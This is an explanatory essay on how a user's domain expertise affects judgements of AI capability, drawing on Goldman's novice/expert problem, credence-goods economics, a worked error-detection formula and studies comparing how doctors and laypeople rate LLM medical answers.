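# How a user's own domain expertise shapes what they believe about AI capability

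## What do "expertise" and "belief about AI capability" mean here?

An AI system's perceived capability is what its users believe it can do and how often they believe it gets things right. These beliefs depend partly on what a user already knows about the subject of the task. A physician can check a chatbot's medical answer against her own knowledge of medicine, which most patients can't do. Research on this difference mostly concerns large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on text and can answer questions and write prose or code.

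In January 2026, Washington Post technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler gave ten years of his Apple Watch data to ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's chatbot for health questions, and asked it to grade his heart. It gave him an F. Fowler writes in his column *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) that he panicked and went for a run, then sent the report to his doctor, who told him that his risk of a heart attack was very low. The cardiologist Eric Topol also looked at the results, called them baseless, and said the product was not ready to give any medical advice.

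The faults were mostly medical. The analysis relied on the watch's estimate of VO2 max, the most oxygen a body can use during exercise. A proper measurement takes a treadmill and a mask, and independent researchers have found that the watch's estimates can run low, by 13% on average. The analysis also relied on heart-rate variability, which Topol considered too fuzzy to base a verdict on. One fault took no medical knowledge to spot, as the grade varied between F and B when Fowler repeated the question. In the chatbot's defence, MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* (2026) pointed out that the chatbot's replies had described the grade as based on watch data alone. The grade rose only to a D after Fowler added his medical records.

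### Three things called expertise

Topol had domain expertise, meaning knowledge and practised skill in the subject of the task. *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (Goldman, 2001) defines an expert as someone with a large store of true beliefs in a domain and the skill to apply them to new questions. A novice, or lay user, lacks domain expertise for the task at hand, so a cardiologist is a novice when a chatbot drafts his lease.

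AI experience is familiarity with AI systems, from use or technical study. A person can know that a chatbot may answer the same question differently the second time without knowing what VO2 max is. AI experience and domain expertise can also have separate effects. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), participants made an approve-or-reject decision, talked to an AI system and decided again, and 38 to 44% of them switched from approval to rejection. Those with more AI literacy, which is closely related to AI experience, relied on the AI somewhat more, over and above the effect of their trust in its competence. The association was modest (a path coefficient of 0.18), and it doesn't show whether they were right to rely on it more.

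General education is the loosest of these ideas. A history degree doesn't equip someone to check a drug dose, though it may help them notice that two paragraphs contradict each other. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students about explanations of electrical circuits. They chose circuits because the students would understand them only in part. The students were highly educated and technically trained, but whether they count as experts depends on the subject.

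Published experiments often blur these distinctions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of how well people sort good AI advice from bad. Twenty used novices, and the review groups the other two under "Domain/AI Users", a category that merges knowledge of the subject with knowledge of the tool.

### Four things that studies measure

A researcher can ask someone to rate one output, for instance by scoring an answer for accuracy. She can ask what the system can do in general, which measures perceived capability. She can ask about trust, the attitude of expecting the system to help in an uncertain situation. Or she can observe whether the person acts on the output, which is reliance. Readers of this research, and sometimes the researchers themselves, confuse these measures.

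A rating of one output is weak evidence of how capable the rater thinks the system is. Fowler's chatbot produced an F once and a B another time, and a doctor who marks down one answer may still think the system is good overall. Ratings of many outputs across the range of tasks the rater has in mind are much better evidence.

Perceived capability, or competence, is only one part of trust, which Pal and colleagues define as also including beliefs about benevolence and integrity. Someone may therefore distrust a chatbot over privacy while thinking it very good at diagnosis. Perceived competence seems to matter most for behaviour. In *Personalized to Persuade*, it was the only dimension of trust that predicted reliance, with a coefficient of 0.21.

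Trust is a poor predictor of reliance. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which a person's general propensity to trust did not predict whether they relied on AI. The students whom Pal and colleagues interviewed thought human teachers were more reliable than chatbots but used chatbots more, because a chatbot is available at two in the morning and nobody judges them for asking a stupid question. The study interviewed eight students and measured reliance by what they said they preferred, so it shows that people can rely more on a source they trust less, but not how often this happens.

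We also can't safely infer belief from reliance, because people rely on tools they doubt when they are short of time or have no alternative. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations with LLMs, similarly notes that chat records show what users typed next but leave their private beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved.

### Good and bad reliance

To judge whether reliance was appropriate, a researcher also has to know whether the AI was right. Over-reliance is following AI output when it is wrong, as when a patient takes an incorrect dose suggested by a chatbot. Under-reliance is rejecting output that is right, as when a lawyer discards an accurate contract summary because a machine wrote it. Raees and Papangelis adopt a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference.

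Good results alone do not meet that standard. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, of which 95 are right. A user who accepts them all ends up with 95 right answers without exercising any judgement. A user who rejects ten at random will, on average, reject 9.5 right answers and 0.5 wrong ones. Her detection rate, the share of the AI's errors that she notices, is 10%, and so is her false alarm rate, the share of correct answers that she wrongly judges to be errors. A user can tell right answers from wrong ones only if her detection rate is higher than her false alarm rate. The two rates also affect how many mistakes she thinks the system makes.

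Calibration is how closely people's confidence matches how often they, or the AI, are right. Someone who is 90% sure of each of twenty chatbot answers is well calibrated if eighteen are correct, and overconfident if only twelve are.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion, or to stop checking, even when other evidence shows that the machine is wrong. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring algorithms, quotes a definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues that distinguishes two kinds of resulting mistakes. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine failed to flag it, and a commission error when they follow a machine's bad instruction. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports both. Correct computer alerts cut participants' prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%.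 When the software failed to flag a dangerous prescription, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who had no software. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act uses the term and requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to remain aware of this tendency.

### How can a novice judge an expert?

Fowler got an F from a chatbot and a reassuring "no" from his doctor, which left him with what Goldman calls the novice/2-experts problem. A lay person has to decide which of two supposed experts to believe without becoming an expert himself. The problem goes back to Plato, whose Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. A scientist can judge a colleague by comparing the colleague's claims with her own opinions on the subject, but a novice has no such opinions, or none he can rely on. The philosopher John Hardwig concluded that lay reliance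 on experts is necessarily blind. Goldman thinks it need not be, because a novice who lacks an expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have reasons to think the expert has good ones.

Goldman lists five places the novice could look for such reasons: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge expertise (including credentials), evidence of interests and biases, and track records. He was writing about people, but the philosopher P. D. Magnus asks a similar question about LLMs in *On trusting chatbots* (2025) and finds that the usual ways of vetting a source mostly fail.

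Even when experts are human, their arguments help a novice less than one might hope. Most of an expert's premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot check whether they are true. Goldman does allow that if one expert answers every objection and her rival never manages to, the novice may infer that she knows more. He is warier of quick, smooth delivery, because a witness can be coached to speak that way. The manner of an answer is even weaker evidence of expertise when the answer comes from a chatbot. Magnus argues that people who can write like physicists tend to know some physics, because people usually learn the two together. An LLM learns the style whether or not the content is true. Lay users still judge answers by their style. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), an analysis of Reddit accounts of AI-generated legal advice, found that people relied on the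 advice because it sounded like a lawyer's and had a reassuring tone.

Counting the experts who agree has a subtler flaw, which Goldman shows with a little probability. Let X and Y be two advisers who both believe a hypothesis H. The weight of their joint testimony is a ratio, namely how likely they both are to believe H if it is true, divided by how likely they both are to believe it if it is false. That ratio splits into two factors:

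[P(X believes H, given H) / P(X believes H, given not-H)] × [P(Y believes H, given H and X's belief) / P(Y believes H, given not-H and X's belief)]

Suppose X believes H 80% of the time when it is true and 40% of the time when it is false. The first factor is 2. If Y is equally good and independent of X, the second factor is also 2 and their product is 4, which would take a novice from even odds to 80% confidence. If Y just repeats X, the second factor is 1, and the novice stays at the 67% that X alone would justify. In *When experts disagree*, Coady disputes this formal argument but agrees that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea.

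Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, leaves the user little better off than asking once. Goldman's reasoning implies the same wherever the answers share their sources of error. But if the answers disagree, as when the same data get an F and then a B, even a user who knows no cardiology can tell that at least one is wrong.

Credentials and expert appraisals are available for chatbots, though only indirectly. Topol's verdict on ChatGPT Health is one example, and published tests serve a similar purpose. Magnus denies that a chatbot can itself be an authority, because it models discourse and not the world. He considers a counterexample, a small language model that was trained on games of Othello and turned out to contain a representation of the board. He replies that in a general chatbot any such model is mixed in with everything else people have written.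 His examples come from ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023, and this is now the most dated part of his argument. Goldman's track-record test depends only on whether the answers are right, so a system could pass it however it works internally. Magnus makes a stronger point when he warns that an accuracy figure for one chatbot does not carry over to another, to the same one after an update, or to a different topic.

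Users can easily find evidence of bias but have trouble using it. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Anyone can find out that a company profits when people use its chatbot. But the company has that interest whether the chatbot's answer is right or wrong, so knowing about it might justify more caution about every answer without helping the user pick out the errors.

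Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. They work because an esoteric claim, which only experts can assess, can later become exoteric, so that novices can check it too. Few people can calculate whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to tell whether it happens. Similarly, a car owner who couldn't have diagnosed a fault can see that the car starts after the repair. Chatbot users can often check an answer in the same way, by running the code or cooking the recipe.

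A source's record on familiar questions may not carry over to new ones. Magnus uses "calibration" to mean testing a source on what one already knows and then trusting it on the rest, rather than the match between confidence and accuracy. It would be an odd coincidence if a human source's knowledge ended exactly where one's own did. ChatGPT, however, gave him a decent account of inductive risk, a well-known topic in the philosophy of science, but bad answers about the closely related but obscure James–Rudner–Douglas thesis. One answer named the thesis's originators as William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader who knew only the name of the thesis could catch that error, but would have missed a wrong answer with the right surnames.

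### Goods whose quality the buyer cannot judge

A track record also helps only if the results show whether the advice was good, and often they do not. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, called services of this kind credence goods. The term extended an earlier classification, which Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) illustrate in *The Economics of Credence Goods* with petrol, clothes and wine. Everyone knows the qualities of petrol, and a buyer can inspect clothes before paying and judge wine by drinking it. With a credence good, she may not be able to judge the quality even afterwards. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, explain that a customer can typically tell whether a repair solved the problem, but not whether all of it was necessary.

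Domain expertise can remove the difficulty. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) observe in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that a patient with a medical education may be able to tell whether a proposed treatment is needed. They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. The theory predicts a gap in this direction, though knowledge may not explain all of it, since doctors may also differ from their patients in health and in willingness to have surgery.

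*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) places AI advice on medicine, money and law in these same markets. The fit is imperfect because the standard model assumes that the seller knows what the customer needs and may profit by lying about it, whereas a company that runs a chatbot usually doesn't know which of its current answers are wrong. The buyer's side of the model still fits well. If Fowler had never called his doctor, he might have stayed healthy for another decade and credited the running he took up because his F frightened him. An agent, an AI system that carries out a task of many steps with little human input, can make quality even harder to judge if its user sees only the finished work.

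Much of the everyday checking of AI is informal oversight by ordinary users, who notice errors, correct them, complain, or stop using the system. All of this depends on noticing the errors, and a buyer of credence goods, whose quality is hard to judge even after use, can be badly served for years without realizing it.

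## Why would an expert and a novice judge the same AI output differently?

Simple arithmetic with detection and false alarm rates shows how much an expert and a novice can differ in their judgment of an AI system after reading the same answers. The numbers are invented, and the formula is only an illustration.

Let e be the system's true error rate, h the user's detection rate and f her false alarm rate. The error rate she perceives, p, is

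p = e·h + (1 − e)·f

The first term is the errors the user catches, and the second is the correct answers the user wrongly rejects. Suppose an expert catches 80% of errors and wrongly rejects 10% of correct answers (h = 0.80, f = 0.10), while a novice catches 15% and wrongly rejects 2% (h = 0.15, f = 0.02).

Suppose an expert catches 80% of wrong answers and mistakes 10% of correct answers for errors, while a novice catches 15% and mistakes 2%. If a weak system gets 20% of its answers wrong, the expert perceives an error rate of 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 24%, slightly above the true rate. The novice perceives 0.20 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.02 = 4.6%, less than a quarter of the true rate. If a strong system gets 2% wrong, the expert perceives 11.4%, nearly six times the true rate, and the novice perceives 2.3%, close to the true rate.

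| True error rate | Expert perceives | Novice perceives | Who is closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 38% | 7.2% | Expert |
| 20% | 24% | 4.6% | Expert |
| 10% | 17% | 3.3% | Nearly equal |
| 5% | 13.5% | 2.7% | Novice |
| 2% | 11.4% | 2.3% | Novice |

### When is each of them right?

A user's estimate is unbiased when p = e, which happens when the errors she misses are exactly as numerous as the correct answers she rejects:

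e·(1 − h) = (1 − e)·f

Solving for e gives e = f / (f + 1 − h), which is about 33% for the expert (0.10 / 0.30) and about 2.3% for the novice (0.02 / 0.87). Each overestimates the error rate of any system that errs less often than their own figure and underestimates it for any system that errs more often. Their estimates are equally far from the truth when the system gets about 10% of its answers wrong.

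The novice estimates the strong system's error rate accurately only by luck. Its 1,000 answers contain 20 errors. She objects to about 23 answers, but only 3 of those are errors, and she misses the other 17. The expert objects to 114 answers and so judges the system's reliability much less accurately, but she misses only 4 errors. Anyone who wanted the mistakes caught would still choose the expert, though they would also have to recheck 98 good answers.

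Rearranging the formula as p = f + e·(h − f) shows how much of an improvement each person can see. When the error rate drops from 20% to 2%, the expert's estimate of it falls by 12.6 percentage points and the novice's by 2.3. But the expert's estimate cannot fall below 10%, because she would reject a tenth of even a perfect system's answers.

The two rates won't stay fixed in practice. As systems improve, the remaining errors may be harder to spot, but this has little effect on the expert's opinion. If her detection rate with the strong system halves to 40%, the error rate she perceives falls only from 11.4% to 10.6%, because most of her objections were false alarms. The formula also assumes that both people read the same answers, although experts and novices often ask different questions and use different versions of a system. It covers one subject at a time, so it leaves out how people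 generalise from one field to another.

### Do real people have rates like these?

A study of people learning introductory statistics found a figure roughly similar to the novice's 15%. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a teaching chatbot and planted factual errors in its answers. The 177 participants had an online textbook, a search engine and a small bonus for reporting problems, but had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Some may have noticed errors without reporting them, so the true detection rate could be higher. It can't have been very high, though, because participants who saw the errors got 25 to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66% in a group whose chatbot made no errors.

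Part of the trouble was that some learners looked up an answer only if it conflicted with something they already knew, which is a reasonable policy for an expert but a poor one for a beginner.

People with training in a subject can reject both wrong and right AI answers at high rates. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, showed 38 engineering students four physics solutions by GPT-5.1, two right and two wrong. The students rejected the wrong solutions 92% of the time, but they also rejected the right ones 21% of the time. Overall, they rejected solutions 57% of the time, although only half were wrong. The study used only four questions, and one of them accounted for 12 of the 16 times a student wrongly rejected a right solution. A survey about AI errors may also have made the students more suspicious,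 which would raise both rates.

AI experience had no consistent effect across these two studies. The more often the engineering students used AI, the fewer solutions they judged correctly (a correlation of −0.36), but in the statistics study, people with less chatbot experience reported fewer errors.

A third experiment comes closer to testing whether knowledge makes people more responsive to the true error rate. *When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 252 learners to groups. Three of the groups received LLM feedback on maths problems, which was never wrong in one group, wrong half the time in another and always wrong in the third. Learners rated the feedback as less accurate the more errors it contained, and those who had scored higher on a pre-test were better at recognising wrong feedback. The formula gives this pattern when h − f is larger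 for people who know more. However, a system that is always wrong is unusual, and the result may not hold for systems that are wrong 2% of the time.

### What do novices go by?

People who can't check a claim have to judge it by other features. In *How experts and novices judge other people's knowledgeability from language use*, Bower, Han and colleagues (2024) studied how people do this with human-written text. In the study, 100 people described pictures on subjects such as basketball and classic rock, and took a quiz on each subject. Another 160 people read pairs of descriptions, guessed which writer had scored higher on the quiz, and took the quizzes themselves.

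Judges at every level of knowledge favoured writers who gave specific details, such as names or book titles. This was sensible, because writers who scored above 90% gave about three times as many specific statements as those who scored below 50%, and only 14% of all such statements were false. The judges differed in how they treated false details, such as the claim that Stephen King wrote *Jurassic Park*. Bower and colleagues' estimates imply that a judge who got half the quiz questions right gave a false detail a little under half as much credit as a true one, while a judge who got 90% right gave it essentially none. To the less knowledgeable judges, a writer who added false details looked more knowledgeable than one who added nothing.

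The habit does little harm when the writers are people who mostly tell the truth. But Magnus's point about style also applies to detail, because an LLM can supply names and figures whether or not they are correct.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested a still simpler cue, the length of an explanation, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Nature Machine Intelligence, 2025). They gave 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, along with an LLM's answers, and asked them to estimate how likely each answer was to be right. Some participants saw multiple-choice questions from school and professional subjects, with answers from GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions with answers from GPT-4o.

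In the first experiment, 122 participants saw the LLMs' default explanations. The researchers measured how often a participant was more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. This measure, the AUC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for telling the two apart perfectly. Participants averaged 0.59 to 0.60, while the probabilities that the LLMs internally assigned to their own answers scored 0.75 to 0.78. Those probabilities therefore contained usable information about the LLMs' reliability that didn't reach participants.

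In the second experiment, with 179 different participants, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The barest version, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Participants were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones. The Bayes factor was 25, meaning the data were 25 times as likely if length made a difference as if it made none. Participants were also more confident in short explanations than in the barest version. But the extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones (the AUC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the barest).

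A longer explanation makes the reader object less often to both right and wrong answers, which lowers both h and f in the formula. A novice's low false alarm rate therefore may not be a sign of good judgement.

Participants responded sensibly when the LLM expressed doubt. Steyvers and colleagues reanalysed the ratings, keeping only the explanations whose stated certainty matched the LLM's internal probability, and found that participants' confidence then tracked accuracy better. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they doubted. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they followed the LLM's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the LLM's answer was right 39% of the time.

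These results are good evidence about novices but weak evidence about experts. Participants who rated their own knowledge of a topic above 50% had an AUC of 0.60 with GPT-3.5, against 0.58 for the rest, which is no evidence of a difference. But those were self-ratings, and Bower and Steinbach, who measured knowledge directly with quizzes and a pre-test respectively, did find an effect. The LLMs that participants judged are also old, and they got only 50 to 63% of the questions right because the researchers picked many on which they were unsure. How much people overestimated those LLMs is therefore weak evidence of how much they overestimate current ones.

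Newer evidence suggests that the length of an answer matters. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (2026), Li and colleagues made a teaching chatbot less wordy, and learners became better at detecting errors that involved logical fallacies. A careful reader may spot such errors without knowing the subject, and a shorter answer leaves less text to check.

Users describe checking AI output both against what they know and by how it is worded. In the interviews for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), one person recognised ChatGPT's mistakes on topics they had already been researching. Another sometimes suspected a mistake when ChatGPT found "a weird way to say it", but this method doesn't catch wrong answers that are well written. Time and effort also matter. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) relied more on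 surface cues as the tasks became denser, even though they were deliberately comparing several LLMs.

### What do experts look for?

Experts notice more errors partly because they look for different things. For *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) interviewed five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten lay users who had received help from a dietitian or tutor. Each participant read three prompts, such as a request from someone with Crohn's disease for dietary advice, and wrote down criteria that a good answer should meet. They then read three LLM answers to each prompt and revised their criteria. Five LLMs did the same exercise.

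The dietitians wrote criteria that they could not have taken from the prompt. For a question about breakfast cereal, one wanted recommendations with less than 20% of the recommended daily value of added sugar and at least 10% of the daily value of both fibre and protein. A lay user wanted the answer to list every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. One LLM wrote a criterion requiring a "detailed assessment" of added sugars but gave no threshold. The teachers were similarly specific. One wanted the answer to tell a student that he had divided when he should have subtracted, whereas a lay user wanted a few introductory sentences on quadratic equations to ease the reader in.

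Before they saw any answers, none of the experts wrote criteria about visual formatting, while lay users wrote an average of 1.8 in nutrition and 1.0 in maths. In nutrition, experts averaged 2.6 criteria about asking the user follow-up questions, and lay users wrote none. The groups also had a lot in common. In maths, both averaged 5.6 criteria about reasoning and justification.

The gap narrowed once people saw the answers. Experts began to ask for bulleted lists and an encouraging tone, and in maths they wrote slightly more formatting criteria than lay users did. The dietitians also wrote more criteria than lay users about whether an answer was understandable (4.2 against 1.8). So experts care about presentation as well as facts, and they differ from novices mainly in having standards ready before they read an answer.

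Those standards sometimes lead an expert to object to an answer that contains nothing false. One dietitian did not want the term "glycemic index" in an answer, while an LLM added a criterion that the answer should explain how refined grains relate to it. One teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step, while an LLM's criteria called for the next steps as well. The lay users might have been happy with the fuller answers.

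This complicates the idea of a false alarm. Suppose that 2 answers in 100 contain a false statement, and 10 others are accurate but leave out something a dietitian considers essential. A dietitian who objects to all 12 sees a 12% error rate. A researcher who counts only false statements records 2 detections and 10 false alarms among 98 correct answers. That is a false alarm rate of about 10%, the figure the formula used for the expert. Yet the dietitian has made no mistakes by her own standard. Some of the disagreement between experts and novices may therefore be about what an answer should contain, and counting factual errors more accurately would not settle it.

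The study by Szymanski and colleagues can't show how often this happens, because it had only 20 participants, who wrote criteria and did not score the answers. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) found similar strictness among experts who judged a system for answering questions about academic papers. These experts were exacting about numbers, tables and figures, and one checked whether the system had taken information from a paper's main text or its figures. They also valued a system that expressed uncertainty, and worried that believable fabrications would mislead the general public.

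### Compared with whom?

An expert and a novice can agree on how many of an AI's answers are wrong and still disagree about how capable it is. Suppose a chatbot gets 80 out of 100 tax questions right. A novice who would get 40 right would be impressed, because she compares the chatbot with herself. A tax adviser whose good colleagues get 95 right would compare it with them and not think it good enough for the job.

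One plausible explanation, which has only indirect support, draws on social comparison theory. According to the theory, people who lack clear objective criteria judge ability by comparing themselves with relevant others. *Comparing Human Ability with Generative AI* applies the theory to journalism and communication students. A novice often has no such criteria for judging an answer about tax, and she may not know any tax advisers.

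The experiment by Steyvers and colleagues shows how low a novice's standard for judging AI can be. Participants' median estimate of their own accuracy on similar multiple-choice questions was between 30% and 45%, depending on the topic. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 correctly answered 55% and 50% of the questions selected for the study, so even a system that was wrong about half the time would have done better than most participants expected to do themselves.

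Comparing the AI with oneself can be reasonable. In *The Best Available Human Standard*, an essay on One Useful Thing, the business professor Ethan Mollick proposes asking whether the best available AI would do a better job than the best human actually available at a given time and place. For a patient who can't see a doctor for three months, that human may be the patient.

The comparison may also change with the task. In *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Use in Routine Mental Health Practice Among Australian Clinicians*, 72% of the clinicians who had used AI to prepare administrative documents rated it better than a human at the task. The figure was only 45% among those who had used it for formal diagnosis and 39% among those who had used it for treatment planning. The clinicians may have held AI to a higher standard in the work they had trained for, or AI may have been worse at that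 work. The question compared AI with "a human", which a clinician could take to mean an office assistant for paperwork and a fellow clinician for treatment.

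## Do doctors and patients rate the same AI medical answers differently?

Doctors and patients can disagree sharply about whether the same written answer is medically accurate, but they disagree less about whether it is clear and sympathetic.

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested how lay readers react to inaccurate answers. They collected 150 patient questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, a telemedicine site, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. GPT-3, released in 2020, is far weaker than the models of 2026.

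Four physicians from Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, judged whether each AI answer was accurate: "yes", "maybe" or "no". An answer counted as high accuracy if nobody chose "no" and at most two physicians chose "maybe". It counted as low accuracy if most verdicts were "maybe" or "no". By this standard, 56% of the AI answers had high accuracy and 44% had low accuracy.

Shekar and colleagues then ran three experiments with about 100 lay participants each. Every participant read ten questions, each with one answer from a pool that contained 30 answers by doctors, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers.

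In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% of the time for doctors' answers, 53% for high-accuracy AI answers and 50% for low-accuracy ones, which is close to chance. Their confidence averaged nearly 4 on a five-point scale, whether they had guessed right or wrong.

In the second experiment, a new group rated the answers without any information about who wrote them.

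| Lay participants' ratings | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfying (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Participants rated the high-accuracy AI answers significantly higher than the doctors' answers on the first three measures. Ratings of the low-accuracy AI answers did not differ significantly from those of the doctors' answers on any of the four.

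As a rough estimate, lay participants rejected 13% of the AI's wrong answers and 5% of its correct ones, if every low-accuracy answer counts as wrong and every high-accuracy answer as correct. At those rates, a lay reader of all 150 AI answers would reject about 8.5% of them, although the physicians had put 44% in the low-accuracy group. The same reader would reject 19% of the doctors' answers.

The doctors may have scored badly because of how they wrote. One HealthTap reply about taping fingers is full of typos, and another copies the patient's question before answering it. Participants found the doctors' answers harder to understand (3.97 out of 5, against 4.58 for high-accuracy and 4.48 for low-accuracy AI answers). Length can't explain much of this difference, since all three kinds of answer averaged 40 to 47 words.

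In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, MIT Media Lab's summary of the study, the researchers warn that such trust can lead to misdiagnosis and harm. That is plausible, but the participants only imagined being the patient and read finished answers to other people's questions, whereas Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) had people consult chatbots themselves in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

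### Did the physicians mark the AI down?

The "low accuracy" label is also less reliable than it sounds. An answer with three verdicts of "maybe" and one of "yes" received it, although no physician had called the answer inaccurate. The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers.

Knowing that the answers came from AI may have lowered the physicians' marks. Three of the four also rated the doctors' answers, again knowing the source, and gave the AI answers significantly lower marks for accuracy, strength and completeness. Six other physicians from the same institutions rated both sets without knowing the source, and their marks for the two did not differ significantly. The two groups were different people, so some of the gap could come from stricter raters rather than from knowing the source. But if knowing the source did lower the marks, some of the "low accuracy" answers were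 better than their grade, and lay readers misjudged fewer answers than the 44% figure implies.

Labels affected lay readers too, though less consistently. In the third experiment, Shekar and colleagues told participants that all the answers came from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI. Participants trusted the high-accuracy AI answers more if they thought a doctor had written them, but the doctor label didn't affect their trust in the low-accuracy answers. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,455 people about replies to patients' messages. Respondents preferred the AI's replies by 0.30 points on a five-point scale, but they were less satisfied when told that an AI had written a reply than when told that a human had.

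### Do more experienced doctors find more errors?

If domain expertise exposes errors, a senior doctor should find more of them than a junior one. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, compared three doctors with very different amounts of experience. Each doctor reviewed 70 questions about medicines that hospital staff, nearly all physicians, had sent to the drug information centre at Hannover Medical School in 2023. For each question, the doctor read the centre's reply and one from ChatGPT 3.5, and noted whether either contained factual errors.

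| Rater | Years of experience | Found errors in chatbot's answers | Found errors in physicians' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 1 | 45.7% | 5.7% |
| Advanced | 4 | 32.9% | 7.1% |
| Expert | 23 | 55.7% | 17.1% |

The expert found the most errors, but the beginner found more in the chatbot's answers than the advanced rater did. Each level had only one rater, so these differences could reflect experience, personal strictness, or both. The raters also agreed poorly about which answers contained errors. Their Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.486, below the researchers' minimum of 0.667.

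The study also had no answer key, so the expert's extra objections could have identified real errors or been false alarms. The expert flagged 12 of the physicians' answers, while the beginner flagged 4. The gap between the chatbot's and the physicians' flagged error rates was about 40 percentage points for the beginner, 39 for the expert and 26 for the advanced rater. The expert therefore seems more likely to have held all answers to a stricter standard than to have been better at spotting the chatbot's mistakes in particular. The raters' comments support this reading, since they show that the raters counted some omissions as errors.

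The three doctors almost always agreed, preferring the physicians' reply for at least 68 of the 70 questions. But the test was hardly blind, because they could identify the chatbot's reply nearly every time, perhaps from its length (a median of 186 words against 77 for the physicians).

Even the beginner was a qualified doctor with far more medical expertise than most patients, and any doctor should catch some of the chatbot's mistakes. It said that Actrapid, an insulin, was a painkiller and that tazobactam, which doctors give alongside an antibiotic, was a sedative. A patient who injects Actrapid every day might catch the first mistake, but few patients would catch the second. By contrast, the most serious errors that the researchers picked out in the physicians' replies were omissions, such as failing to mention that the blood-pressure drug moxonidine can cause depression. A reader can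 notice an omission only if she already knows what should have been there.

### Can patients tell a better chatbot from a worse one?

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models in pediatric fever management*, compared whether doctors and patients' relatives favoured the same AI system. Both groups scored the answers that ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4.0, YouChat and Perplexity gave to 30 questions about fever in children. YouChat and Perplexity could search the internet. The 19 paediatricians, each with more than ten years' experience, scored both versions of ChatGPT clearly above YouChat and Perplexity. The 120 relatives showed no significant preference, and many gave every answer full marks.

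The researchers later asked some of the relatives why. The relatives lacked the knowledge to judge whether an answer was correct, and they found even answers that doctors considered simple too technical. They also had trouble finding the main point. When asked which fever medicine suits a child with liver or kidney problems, one system discussed the advantages and disadvantages of paracetamol and ibuprofen without recommending either.

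These interviews are more informative than the scores, because the two groups did not rate the same texts. The doctors read answers of up to 500 words, and the relatives read simplified ones of up to 200. The doctors scored accuracy, correctness, completeness and practicality, while the relatives answered questions such as whether the answer made them feel comfortable. Yang and colleagues also withheld 11 answers from the relatives as unsafe or misleading and scored them as zero. Four were by ChatGPT 3.5, one of the two systems the doctors preferred, so the zeros could have hidden a preference for it among the relatives.

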